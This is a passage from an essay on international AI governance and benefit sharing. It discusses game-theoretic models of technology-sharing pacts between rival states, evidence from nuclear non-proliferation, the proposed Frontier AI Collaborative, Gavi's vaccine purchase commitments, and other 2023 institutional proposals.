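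The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the exchange explicit. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the transfer of weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Those countries were being asked to accept permanent inferiority and get nothing in return, and several could have built a bomb within a few years. From mid-1967 the superpowers revised the draft to win them over. Under Article III of the final text, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks, which must not hamper their economic development. Under Article IV, all parties promise "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The nuclear powers also agreed to disarm eventually, without setting a date.

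The historian Dane Swango doubts that this was a bargain. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to getting other countries to accept the text. Both could be right, since a promise can persuade countries to accept a treaty without tightly binding the country that made it.

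### A pact without a court

Stafford and Trager asked when two rivals in AI would keep a similar bargain without outside enforcement. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, separated by a gap in knowledge. It runs for many rounds, so each state can react to what the other has done, unlike the single-contest race model for firms that Bova and colleagues adapted.

A round goes as follows:

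1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research has a probability ν of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It also has a probability φ of causing a failure, such as an accident, that costs both states λ.
3. Any discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of turning out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The race then ends.
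4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead can give the other any amount of the knowledge it lacks.

Each unit of knowledge is worth α per round. If only the leader has it, the leader gets the whole α, and if both have it, each gets α/2. Sharing one unit therefore moves α/2 a round from the leader to the laggard. The state that reaches transformative AI first gains τ in every later round, and the other loses κ. Both states value later rounds somewhat less than earlier ones.

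Under the pact, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older unit of knowledge, so the laggard advances but the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the pact ends for good and the two race.

Both the leader and the laggard can gain from this pact. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying to develop it, and both suffer fewer failures because only one is experimenting. But the leader doesn't share the final discovery. The laggard keeps what it has already received, but from then on it bears the full consequences of having lost. The windfall writers were mainly concerned with the wealth that comes after the breakthrough, and the pact doesn't require the leader to share any of it.

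The pact must be self-enforcing because no court can order a powerful state to hand over its technology. In every round, each side must prefer keeping the deal to breaking it. The leader keeps sharing because otherwise the laggard could resume racing, no further behind than before. The 1946 committee proposed spreading the Authority's plants around the world for a related reason, since a partner that could manage without the agreement would be harder to cheat.

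### Neither too close nor too far behind

When the prize is large, the pact often works only if the laggard is moderately far behind the leader. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

An example with invented numbers, totalled over all rounds, shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100 more than losing to each state. Under the pact, the laggard receives technology worth 40. If it races instead, its own research yields a net 10, and it has some chance of winning. Sharing lowers the leader's payoff by 12 because it gives up some of its advantage. If the leader refuses to share, the laggard's accidents will lower the leader's payoff by 5, and the leader may also lose the race.

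| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain: racing / pact | Leader's loss: racing / pact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 50 / 40 | 45 / 12 | The laggard prefers to race |
| Medium | 20% | 30 / 40 | 25 / 12 | Both accept the pact |
| Large | 5% | 15 / 40 | 10 / 12 | The leader refuses to share |

A close rival has too good a chance of winning to drop out of the race. A distant rival would gladly accept a deal, but it poses so little threat that the leader would rather put up with the race than make concessions to prevent it.

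If the prize is worth only 10, even a rival level with the leader would put just 5 of it at risk. The leader would then expect to lose 10 by racing and 12 by sharing, so it would refuse to share however far behind the rival was. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation possible, because they increase what the leader expects to lose by racing. Stafford and Trager found the same pattern in their full model. In one of their cases, the pact works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. When they lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 and change nothing else, the pact doesn't work at any distance.

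Under other conditions the simpler intuition is correct, and a race can always be avoided if the laggard is far enough behind. This "hopeless laggard" effect can occur with or without sharing. If ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a distant laggard will give up by itself. In the example, if the laggard's own research lost 10 instead of gaining 10, its 5% chance of the prize, worth 5, would not cover the loss. It would drop out, and the leader would owe it nothing.

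If the leader is worried about accidents, it may still share with a laggard that has little or no chance of winning. Suppose each state would lose 13 instead of 5 from the laggard's failures. The laggard's research would then have a net value of 2, so the laggard would still race without a deal. The leader would rather give up 12 than lose 13, however small the laggard's chance of winning. But if ordinary advances are valuable enough, neither effect helps, and the two states race whatever the gap between them.

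This is an uncomfortable way to distribute benefits, because a country gets something only if it might win or might cause an accident, and a poor country that can do neither has nothing to trade. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in the negotiations of the 1960s, when several countries were close enough to building a bomb to worry the superpowers. The effect helps explain why the treaty contains Article IV, but it is a weaker explanation for why the article applies equally to countries with no prospect of a bomb.

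Stafford and Trager also tested versions of the model in which a state can cheat because the other can't see everything it does. In one, the laggard can do research in secret, although it can't openly use what it finds and an accident would expose it. The pact can survive if transformative AI is probably a long way off or if accidents are likely or damaging, because secret research then isn't worthwhile. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to share one unit on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a long run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to share. The laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the pact collapses even though neither state cheated.

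Stafford and Trager say their results are not a basis for firm policy. They leave out third parties, who might be better off if a very dangerous line of research were banned, or worse off if a deal between two great powers delayed something useful.

### Paying the laggard instead

Stafford and Trager also considered a leader that keeps its technology to itself but shares wealth, paying the laggard to stay out of the race. This is the closest their work comes to a windfall payment, but as a deal between states.

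A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and continue its research. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the laggard stops learning while the leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap grows and the leader has less reason to keep paying. In the invented example, the leader would pay up to 45 to stop a close rival, 25 at a medium gap and 10 at a large one. It would pay nothing if the laggard fell so far behind that it would drop out anyway.

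The laggard can foresee this, so it will want to start racing just before the payments stop, while it still has a chance. The leader, expecting that, will stop paying a little earlier, which gives the laggard reason to race earlier still. If both reason this way, the deal can fail before it begins. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the gap, and therefore the laggard's threat, constant.

The unraveling happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away. If discoveries come slowly, the payments may last so long that the laggard doesn't want to interrupt them. Stafford and Trager found some cases in which only a wealth deal works and others in which only a technology deal does. A wealth deal also has a safety advantage, because if something unexpected later tempts the laggard to break the agreement, it will be further behind than under a technology deal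 and a race will be less likely.

Under the Windfall Clause proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm donates a larger share of its profits as they rise, so the most successful firm would give the most. By contrast, a state that pays only to prevent a race gives the most when its lead is small and may give nothing once its lead is secure. It also pays before the major breakthrough, since the model allows no transfers afterwards. The recipient country has no claim based on need or on the risks it has borne, and it receives payments only while it remains a plausible competitor.

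A leader might still share a windfall out of generosity or because its voters demanded it, but the model includes neither motive. If only self-interest sustains the deal, money works well for buying time from a rival but poorly for sharing the gains from winning.

Stafford and Trager mention, but do not model, the possibility that a leader could let the laggard use a system online without revealing how it works. This might be worth more to the laggard than cash. But it would teach the laggard little about building its own system, so the leader might be able to withdraw access later without much fear of a race.

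### Did the nuclear exchange work?

In the model, shared knowledge carries no risk of failure because the leader has already tested it. Sharing nuclear technology carried a different risk, since the recipient could use it to build a bomb.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. In statistical tests, countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. After also studying India and Pakistan, Fuhrmann concluded that suppliers should reconsider such assistance.

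In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's own technical assistance programme and found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. If they are right, the agency's promotion of nuclear technology has sometimes made its inspection work harder.

These correlations are hard to interpret because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help. Some of the link may therefore exist because the desire for a bomb led to the assistance. But such a government would still have learned something useful from the help.

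Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a more reassuring conclusion by asking a narrower question. Miller counted a country as having an energy programme only if it had a power reactor running or under construction, not if it had only signed an agreement or built a research reactor. The data cover each country in each year from 1954 to 2000.

Countries with such a reactor had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20% for the others. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance, but it comes from only about four programmes in countries with reactors. One was Iran's, which began during a war when work on the country's reactor had stopped. When Miller counted only reactors already running, the comparison reversed, with 0.17% for countries with one and 0.25% for those without.

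Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could make a bomb easier to build in any case. Once Miller controlled for this, having a reactor running or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, but this effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven. In seven of Miller's nine main models, energy programmes were associated with slightly lower odds.

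Miller then asked whether an energy programme helped countries that were already trying to build a bomb. Four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. These figures depend on how North Korea is classified, because an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there before abandoning it. If North Korea is counted as having had an energy programme, they become five out of ten and two out of seven. With so few cases, Miller can't rule out that energy programmes pose a real danger, but the record makes it hard to argue that power stations have been a main cause of the spread of nuclear weapons.

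The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Training and research equipment could make a bomb more likely even if a finished power station, with its inspectors and foreign suppliers, does not.

Miller suggests that a nuclear power station might restrain a government from building a bomb because it gives foreign intelligence agencies something to watch and depends on imports that other countries can cut off. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that wants a bomb may therefore do better to avoid civilian nuclear power and keep its whole weapons programme secret. Israel built a reactor in secret, and American analysts underestimated Iraq's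 weapons programme in the 1980s partly because they expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor first.

Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. If so, such cooperation could slow the spread of nuclear weapons even where the recipient's promises were unreliable.

Suppliers also tightened their terms over time. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, and the main group of supplier countries did the same in 1992. Many of the agreements in Fuhrmann's data predate these rules, so they are good evidence about generous help with loose conditions but much weaker evidence about a strict exchange.

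None of these studies can show how many countries would have built a bomb without the treaty. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, and they cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons's finding that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. But many countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and some may never have wanted a bomb. The exchange probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody can say how much.

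AI governance scholars have drawn cautious support from this record. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, acknowledges the dispute over nuclear assistance but considers a non-proliferation agreement the most promising approach to autonomous weapons, with security guarantees for countries that forgo them. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, call non-proliferation, combined with rules on use, the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies. They warn that it may work less well for AI because software is easy to copy and great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as those they impose on others. They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly similar to the one Acheson and Lilienthal's committee proposed in 1946.

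The nuclear evidence supports sharing things that a supplier can withdraw. A supplier can cut off computing power, as it can reactor fuel, but a country with a complete copy of an AI system can keep using it after breaking its promises. In Stafford and Trager's model, however, the laggard holds the leader to the deal because it keeps what it has learned. Making the benefits easier to withdraw therefore leaves a weaker country less able to respond if the leader stops sharing.

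## The Frontier AI Collaborative, July 2023

In July 2023, Trager and Dafoe joined nine other researchers in proposing international institutions for advanced AI. Lewis Ho, the lead author, worked with Dafoe at Google DeepMind, and most of the others were at universities. Ho and colleagues described a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus, an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set safety standards, an AI Safety Project to do research, and a Frontier AI Collaborative to give more people access to the technology. They thought new or existing bodies could do this work, and they did not claim that their way of dividing it was the best.

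Because advanced AI is so expensive to develop, Ho and colleagues suggested that the Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, buy access to existing technology from AI companies or pay them to create suitable technology. It might also build its own systems. Member states and international development programmes would provide the money.

Under the Windfall Clause, a company that AI had made hugely rich would pay the rest of the world. The Frontier AI Collaborative would impose no such obligation, and money would mostly flow from governments and aid donors to AI companies. Google DeepMind could win contracts to supply the technology, as could OpenAI, where another author worked. Somebody has to supply it, so this is no reason to reject the plan.

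### Reaching people the market leaves out

One of the two purposes Ho and colleagues gave the Collaborative was development. They worried that private companies might build systems that handled some languages badly, reflected the wrong values or worked poorly in some parts of the world. Companies might also charge more than many people could pay. And because a competitor can imitate an AI model by collecting its answers, companies might let outsiders send it questions but not examine or modify it. A university that wanted to adapt the model to local crop diseases might need more access.

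Ho and colleagues wanted the Collaborative to do more than buy subscriptions, because cheaper access would do little for a farmer if the system barely worked in their language. It would work with AI companies on suitable systems, and with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people needed and what stopped them from using AI. It would also pay for education and infrastructure.

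Asking people what they need partly answers Heeks's complaint that aid agencies started from what suppliers had to offer. But it does not give those people the power to decide, and Ho and colleagues did not explain how members would share control of the Collaborative.

### Access as a reward for accepting rules

The other, more speculative purpose is to reward countries with membership and safe technology if they accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. This is conditional access, much like the exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. (In Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, the Collaborative serves "safety and governance objectives", but there is no mention of trading membership for compliance.)

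The Governance Organization could set the rules. Ho and colleagues also suggested that governments could refuse AI imports from countries the Organization had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from places without international aviation certification. A country that refused the rules might then lose customers abroad as well as access to the Collaborative's systems.

They also hoped the Collaborative could make a race between states less dangerous. If a neutral coalition had its own powerful AI, falling behind a rival would matter less, and the leading states would have less power over everyone else. The coalition could also use its systems for defence, for example to repair security flaws in power grids or detect disinformation campaigns.

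Such defences would be most useful if dangerous AI became cheap to build. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in six years. But a country has little reason to accept rules in return for a system it could soon build itself, so as costs fell, the Collaborative would have to keep offering newer systems.

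The two purposes lead to different answers to the six questions. Some of the answers below are inferences, because Ho and colleagues left much of the design open.

| Question | Development | Conditional access |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the arrangement bind? | Donors that promise money and companies that sign supply contracts | States that accept the rules, and the Collaborative, which must keep its side of the bargain |
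| What triggers the duty? | Unmet need | Joining an agreement and complying with it |
| What changes hands? | Suitable AI at fair prices, with education and infrastructure | Membership and safe, powerful AI, in return for regulation or military limits |
| Who receives it? | Underserved societies | States that take part |
| For what reason? | Companies may neglect these societies | More states will accept rules if they gain by it |
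| Who enforces it? | Unspecified, though courts could enforce supply contracts | Unspecified, though the Collaborative could withdraw access |

### Whom to admit

If the Collaborative exists for development, it should give priority to a very poor country with hardly any AI researchers, even if that country's government rejects all outside limits on its army. A rich country with a strong computer industry that could soon build a dangerous system would have no claim to join. But if the Collaborative exists to win support for safety rules, it most needs the rich country, and admitting the poor one on easier terms would show other countries that they could have the technology without the rules.

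Ho and colleagues lean towards the stricter approach. They suggest that the Collaborative may have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that have joined a governance regime. Their aim is to avoid spreading dangerous technology, which is a problem for both purposes. But this would give a development programme the entry conditions of an arms-control treaty, and they do not discuss what the Collaborative would owe to people whose governments did not meet those conditions.

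One compromise is to share ordinary tools with everyone and keep the most powerful systems for states that accept the rules. But the more the Collaborative gives away freely, the less it has left to bargain with, until it has only its newest and most capable technology, which is also the most dangerous to hand over. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) recommend something like the first half of this compromise, sharing ordinary tools widely. They think donors could start immediately on digital infrastructure and on AI applications for the SDGs, which carry little risk, while governments discuss more ambitious schemes.

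The purposes also conflict over the form of access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for an American-led partnership to serve its members. Users everywhere could connect to one central system, or a licensed organisation in each country could run its own copy and serve people there. Access to the central system is easier to cut off if a government breaks the rules. Local copies can respond faster and might give local developers more to work with, which is part of the development purpose.

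Dennis and colleagues point out that conditional access to AI can leave a country worse off. If a government plans its public services around a foreign system and the supplier then withdraws it, the country may be more vulnerable than if it had never had the system. The conditions might also forbid the country to develop competing models. Dennis and colleagues therefore treat technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms, as a separate goal from economic growth. The Collaborative could spread cheap, useful AI and still do little for self-determination.

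### How Gavi buys vaccines

Of the models that Ho and colleagues borrow, Gavi is the most instructive for the development side. It pools money from governments and private donors to vaccinate children in poor countries. In a footnote, they point to Gavi's funding of innovation and its bulk contracts with drug companies, especially its advance market commitments.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or isn't yet made in large enough quantities. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain why companies may need one. To use invented numbers, suppose that a vaccine factory costs $300 million and each dose then costs $2 to make. The company needs to charge $3.50 a dose to recover its investment. But once it has built the factory, buyers can push the price down to $2.10, because the company would rather sell at a tiny profit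 than leave the factory idle. Expecting this, the company builds a smaller factory or none at all. Donors can solve the problem by committing in advance to a good price, provided that the company agrees to keep its later price low.

Gavi first tried this with a vaccine against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. At the time, the World Health Organization estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Italy promised the most, $635 million, followed by the United Kingdom with $485 million. The World Bank held the money, and the UN children's agency UNICEF arranged the purchases.

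The scheme opened in 2009. According to Gavi, companies had to sign ten-year supply contracts and charge no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each received a share of the $1.5 billion that matched the share it promised to supply of the target of 200 million doses a year. In 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, which entitled each to $225 million.

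Gavi paid this out as an extra $3.50 a dose on early sales. A company would receive $7 for each of its first 64 million doses and $3.50 for each of the rest. Over ten years it would sell 300 million doses for $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 each. The advance commitment therefore added only 75 cents to the average price, and Gavi and the recipient governments had to pay the other $3.50. Buying the full 200 million doses a year for a decade at the maximum price would have cost them $7 billion on top of the donors' $1.5 billion. Gavi's *Pilot AMC for pneumococcal disease* put its own contribution at up to $1.3 billion by 2015. The donors' pledge therefore worked only because Gavi, as the buyer, also had a large regular budget.

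The results look impressive. Complex vaccines normally reach poor countries ten to fifteen years after rich ones, but Gavi (2020) reported that 60 lower-income countries had introduced this one and that their 48% coverage was slightly above the world average. It estimated that by the end of 2020 the vaccine would have reached more than 225 million children and prevented over 700,000 deaths. The price fell to $2 a dose in 2020, when the Serum Institute of India became the third supplier. The main US public health agency paid $137 a dose in 2019.

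It is less clear how much of this success came from the advance commitment. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the scheme, acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine, which the commitment covered, with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without one. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two vaccines, which may have spread at different speeds for other reasons.

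The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020) notes that Pfizer and GSK, which received most of the subsidy, already had vaccines close to market when the scheme began. The scheme is therefore better evidence that donors can increase the supply of a nearly finished product than that they can get a new one developed.

Some activists also thought Gavi overpaid. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, because both stayed in the scheme when the price fell to $2.90. But donors could not know this beforehand, and offering too little might have left children without a vaccine, which is worse than wasting some money. In one calculation by Kremer and colleagues, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price.

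### What would carry over to AI

Under an advance market commitment for AI, donors could promise extra payments for a system that answers farmers' questions accurately in ten neglected languages. Any company whose system passed an independent test could claim a share, as long as it capped its price and reserved enough computing power for users in poor countries. This example is hypothetical; Ho and colleagues did not design such a commitment.

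The computing power matters for the same reason that factory capacity matters for vaccines. Kremer and colleagues explain that if donors only paid a subsidy on each dose, a company without competitors could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, just more slowly. They therefore favour tying the money to promised capacity. An AI company could similarly exploit a badly written contract by keeping most of its computers for wealthier customers and offering poor countries a slow, overcrowded service.

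Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, found that the best contract terms also change markedly as a product gets closer to market. For a nearly finished product, the main problem is getting companies to make enough of it. Adapting an existing chatbot to another language may be such a case. For a distant product, donors first have to persuade someone to invent it, and they run a greater risk of paying for something that passes every test but that nobody wants. Kremer and colleagues suggest asking recipient governments to pay part of the price in such cases, because a government is unlikely to spend even a little on something useless. Aid agencies could have checked demand this way before they installed telecentres. The governments' share has to be low, though, or it will exclude the countries that most need help.

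The scheme's ten-year contracts also fit AI badly. They make sense for vaccines because a good vaccine remains useful for years, but Ho and colleagues remark that AI models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A ten-year contract for a particular model would soon leave poor countries with an obsolete one, and a contract for whatever the company sells to its best customers would be much harder to price.

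The market failure also differs. Before the commitment, poor countries could expect to wait a decade or more for a new vaccine. Dennis and colleagues report that by January 2025 people in most countries could already use the leading chatbots, and that the companies had excluded only a handful of states. They warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if AI spreads quickly through the market. The Collaborative would probably help most in places that companies have little reason to serve, such as areas with poor internet connections or countries whose languages have few paying customers.

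Delivery is harder to arrange for AI than for a vaccine. A child needs only a few doses of a vaccine, whereas AI in a school or clinic would have running costs like a telecentre's. Even so, Gavi supplied the pneumococcal vaccine only to countries that were poor enough to qualify and were already giving 70% of their children an older combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A similar requirement for AI would stop donors from wasting money on systems that nobody could use, but it would exclude many of the people the Collaborative was meant to reach.

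Gavi also missed some people because it worked mainly through governments. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the pneumococcal scheme gave humanitarian organisations no clear way to get vaccine for people outside the usual health systems. The Collaborative would have the same weakness if only states could join, and requiring those states to accept safety rules would make it worse.

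Gavi never needed such rules, because nobody can turn a pneumonia vaccine into a weapon. It could choose countries by income and ability to deliver vaccines, without considering their militaries. It is therefore a good model for the development purpose but of little use for conditional access. Ho and colleagues took more relevant models for conditional access from nuclear history: the IAEA's fuel bank (a reserve for countries whose ordinary supply of reactor fuel fails) and the Atomic Development Authority of 1946.

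### Doubts about the plan

Ho and colleagues thought that the obstacles to helping underserved people "run much deeper than access alone", and that a Collaborative devoted to global benefit would need to work closely with existing development organisations. It would also have to train people, help build infrastructure and support local businesses that could put AI to use. All this would be expensive, and they were unsure whether the Collaborative would do as much good as other kinds of aid.

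The pneumococcal vaccine shows how demanding that comparison can be. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that, at the scheme's original prices, vaccination saved a year of healthy life for $83. At that rate, a billion dollars would save about 12 million healthy years. An AI system that advises nurses might conceivably do as well, but the nurses might ignore it or lack the medicines it recommends. Until somebody had tested it, a donor would have good reason to choose vaccines.

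Sharing AI could be worthwhile even if it did much less good per dollar than vaccines, which are among the best uses of aid money. It might also raise incomes, which a count of healthy years would leave out. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology can have advantages over cash aid, which often comes with conditions and distortions, and over institutional reform, which may take decades. Their main example is the mobile phone, which has helped people in low-income countries earn a living and get information. But they accept that AI is not yet essential for meeting most basic needs. The case for a Collaborative depends partly on whether AI turns out to be more like the mobile phone or the telecentre, and in 2023 there was little evidence either way.

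Their other main worry was the spread of dangerous technology. An AI system that can find and repair security flaws could also help an attacker exploit them. Restrictions on copying the Collaborative's models would reduce that risk, but members would benefit less from the models.

### Where the ideas came from

The paper's references give some evidence about its origins. Ho and colleagues cite *Decolonial AI* twice in describing the Collaborative, both times in support of AI that suits people private companies might overlook. They cite Vinuesa and colleagues' study of the SDGs for the claim that AI could promote prosperity. On the need for education and infrastructure, they cite the UN's climate technology mechanism and *Capacity Building for Technology Transfer in the African Context*, a 2010 paper by Shakespeare Maya.

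These are real connections to development, but they do not include the researchers who had spent years studying failed computer projects. Ho and colleagues cite nothing by Heeks and do not mention the Digital Solidarity Fund. They agree with those researchers that access is not enough, but they cite climate policy sources for this. Even the link to *Decolonial AI* may owe little to development studies, because two of that paper's three authors worked at DeepMind, as Ho did.

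The references leave out *Superintelligence* and the Windfall Clause report, but they include two works that Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, two of Dafoe's co-authors on the report, helped to write. One is about regulating frontier AI and the other is about governing computing power. The acknowledgements thank a fourth member of the Windfall Clause team, Ben Garfinkel. Miles Brundage had commented on Bostrom's race model in the reading group on *Superintelligence*. So at least two of the 2023 paper's eleven authors, Dafoe and Brundage, knew the windfall tradition well.

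The omission may simply mean that Ho and colleagues wanted a short reference list. They also do not cite Trager and Stafford's model of technology sharing, which bears directly on conditional access, even though Trager is one of the paper's co-authors.

The plan for the Collaborative contains no profit threshold and no schedule of payments that rise with a company's or a country's gains from AI. Although Dafoe had worked on the Windfall Clause, its influence is not visible in the Collaborative's design.

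Later writers combined the ideas more openly. Dennis and colleagues, who thank O'Keefe for his comments, list a share of AI companies' profits as one option for benefit sharing, alongside access to AI systems and the resources to build them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the Windfall Clause, *Decolonial AI* and the 2023 paper, which Gabriel had commented on. They treat redistribution and international partnerships as different ways of meeting the same obligation, and leave open which would work best for a particular technology.

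## Other offers to states in 2023, and what governments took up

The Frontier AI Collaborative was one of 49 proposals for new international AI bodies that *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed and sorted by function. Many would create an inspectorate similar to the IAEA. Only five, including the Collaborative, were classed as distributing benefits or access.

But an inspectorate needs members, and a government considering joining will ask what it would receive and what it would have to give up. Four other proposals from 2023 differ widely on both.

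### OpenAI's inspectors

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, contains a principle that writers in either tradition could have endorsed. The company wanted the benefits of artificial general intelligence, access to it and governance of it to be "widely and fairly shared", and hoped for a global conversation about how to do this. The paper described OpenAI's own safeguards, which were a cap on its investors' returns and a nonprofit that could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders and pay for a huge experiment in universal basic income. Governments could claim nothing under these safeguards, though OpenAI did want major governments to have insight into the largest training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models.

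That May, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were more specific. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, restrict their release and demand audits. Companies could adopt some of these rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then impose them. The founders also suggested that governments combine the leading projects into one, or limit how fast AI at the frontier could improve each year. Companies below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

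A country without a leading AI project would give up little under this plan, at least until it wanted to build one, and would gain some protection from other countries' mistakes. The United States would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most valuable companies. Neither country would receive technology or money. Altman and his co-founders included inspections like the IAEA's but left out its technical assistance. They thank Jade Leung, a co-author of the Windfall Clause report, so they had access to an expert on profit sharing.

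That leaves fear of disaster as the main reason to join, which is the plan's weakest point. OpenAI argued that stopping superintelligence would be very hard because the potential gains are enormous, the cost falls every year and more groups are trying to build it. Each of these is also a reason for an ambitious government to stay outside the inspectorate. Tracking computing power and electricity might expose a large secret project, but governments would first have to allow the tracking. Maas and Villalobos cite two critics, Drexel and Depp, who expect such intrusive oversight to be too difficult to negotiate. Other critics point out how slowly the IAEA developed. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons after 1968 and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997.

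OpenAI returned to benefits in June 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI outlines vision to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone equally* reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want billions of people to have access to highly capable AI so they can solve problems and start businesses. As NDTV describes it, the offer is to individuals rather than states.

### A share for poorer countries

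The offer that sounds most generous came from the Elders, a group of former presidents and senior officials founded by Nelson Mandela. In May 2023 they called for a new agency modelled on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and added that AI's benefits "must also be shared with poorer countries". They mentioned the Sustainable Development Goals and an existential threat to humanity within a few lines of each other. Maas and Villalobos list the Elders' plan under both enforcement and the distribution of benefits.

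The Elders proposed that states receive a share of the benefits and submit to safety rules, but did not say whether a country had to accept the rules to get its share. The treaty they took as a model offers help as part of an exchange, but saying that benefits "must" be shared makes them sound more like a right.

The Elders also did not say what the benefits would be or who would provide them. This is the plan's main weakness, because the incentive for poor countries depends on how generous rich countries are.

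They were much more precise about procedure. They encouraged countries to ask the International Law Commission, through the UN General Assembly, to draft the treaty. The Assembly elects the commission's 34 legal experts, and developing countries have most of the Assembly's votes, so they would have real influence over the text. But the process can be slow. In 1989 the Assembly asked the commission to consider an international criminal court, and the court's founding treaty took effect in 2002, without the United States, China or Russia. An AI agency without the United States and China would have little to inspect or share.

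After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where governments and companies had again made only voluntary commitments, Robinson repeated the request in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*. In 2026, The Elders and their allies warned in *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* that the gap in governance was becoming a crisis.

### Certification and exclusion

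Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, gave governments a more forceful reason to join. They developed the import ban that Ho and colleagues had suggested a month earlier (Trager and Ho worked on both papers). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, summarise how it would grow:

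1. A group of states, perhaps only a few major ones at first, sets up the organisation and agrees on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state makes and enforces its own regulations, and the organisation checks that these meet the standards.
3. To be certified, a state must ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries.
4. It may also have to ban exports of AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.
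5. Other states then have a reason to seek certification, because they want the trade.

The third step increases the pressure as more countries join, because each new member closes another market to those still outside. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year a country's lax rules save its companies $1 billion and it exports $20 billion of goods containing its own AI. If certified countries buy 4% of those goods, staying out costs $800 million in lost sales, which is less than the lax rules save, but if they buy 30%, it costs $6 billion.

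Similar pressure already works in finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries that fall short, and foreign banks become wary of dealing with them. Trager and colleagues used the task force as one of their models, along with the UN bodies for aviation and shipping. Another advantage, according to Maas and Villalobos, is that companies would be less likely to lose trade secrets if each country's own regulator did the monitoring.

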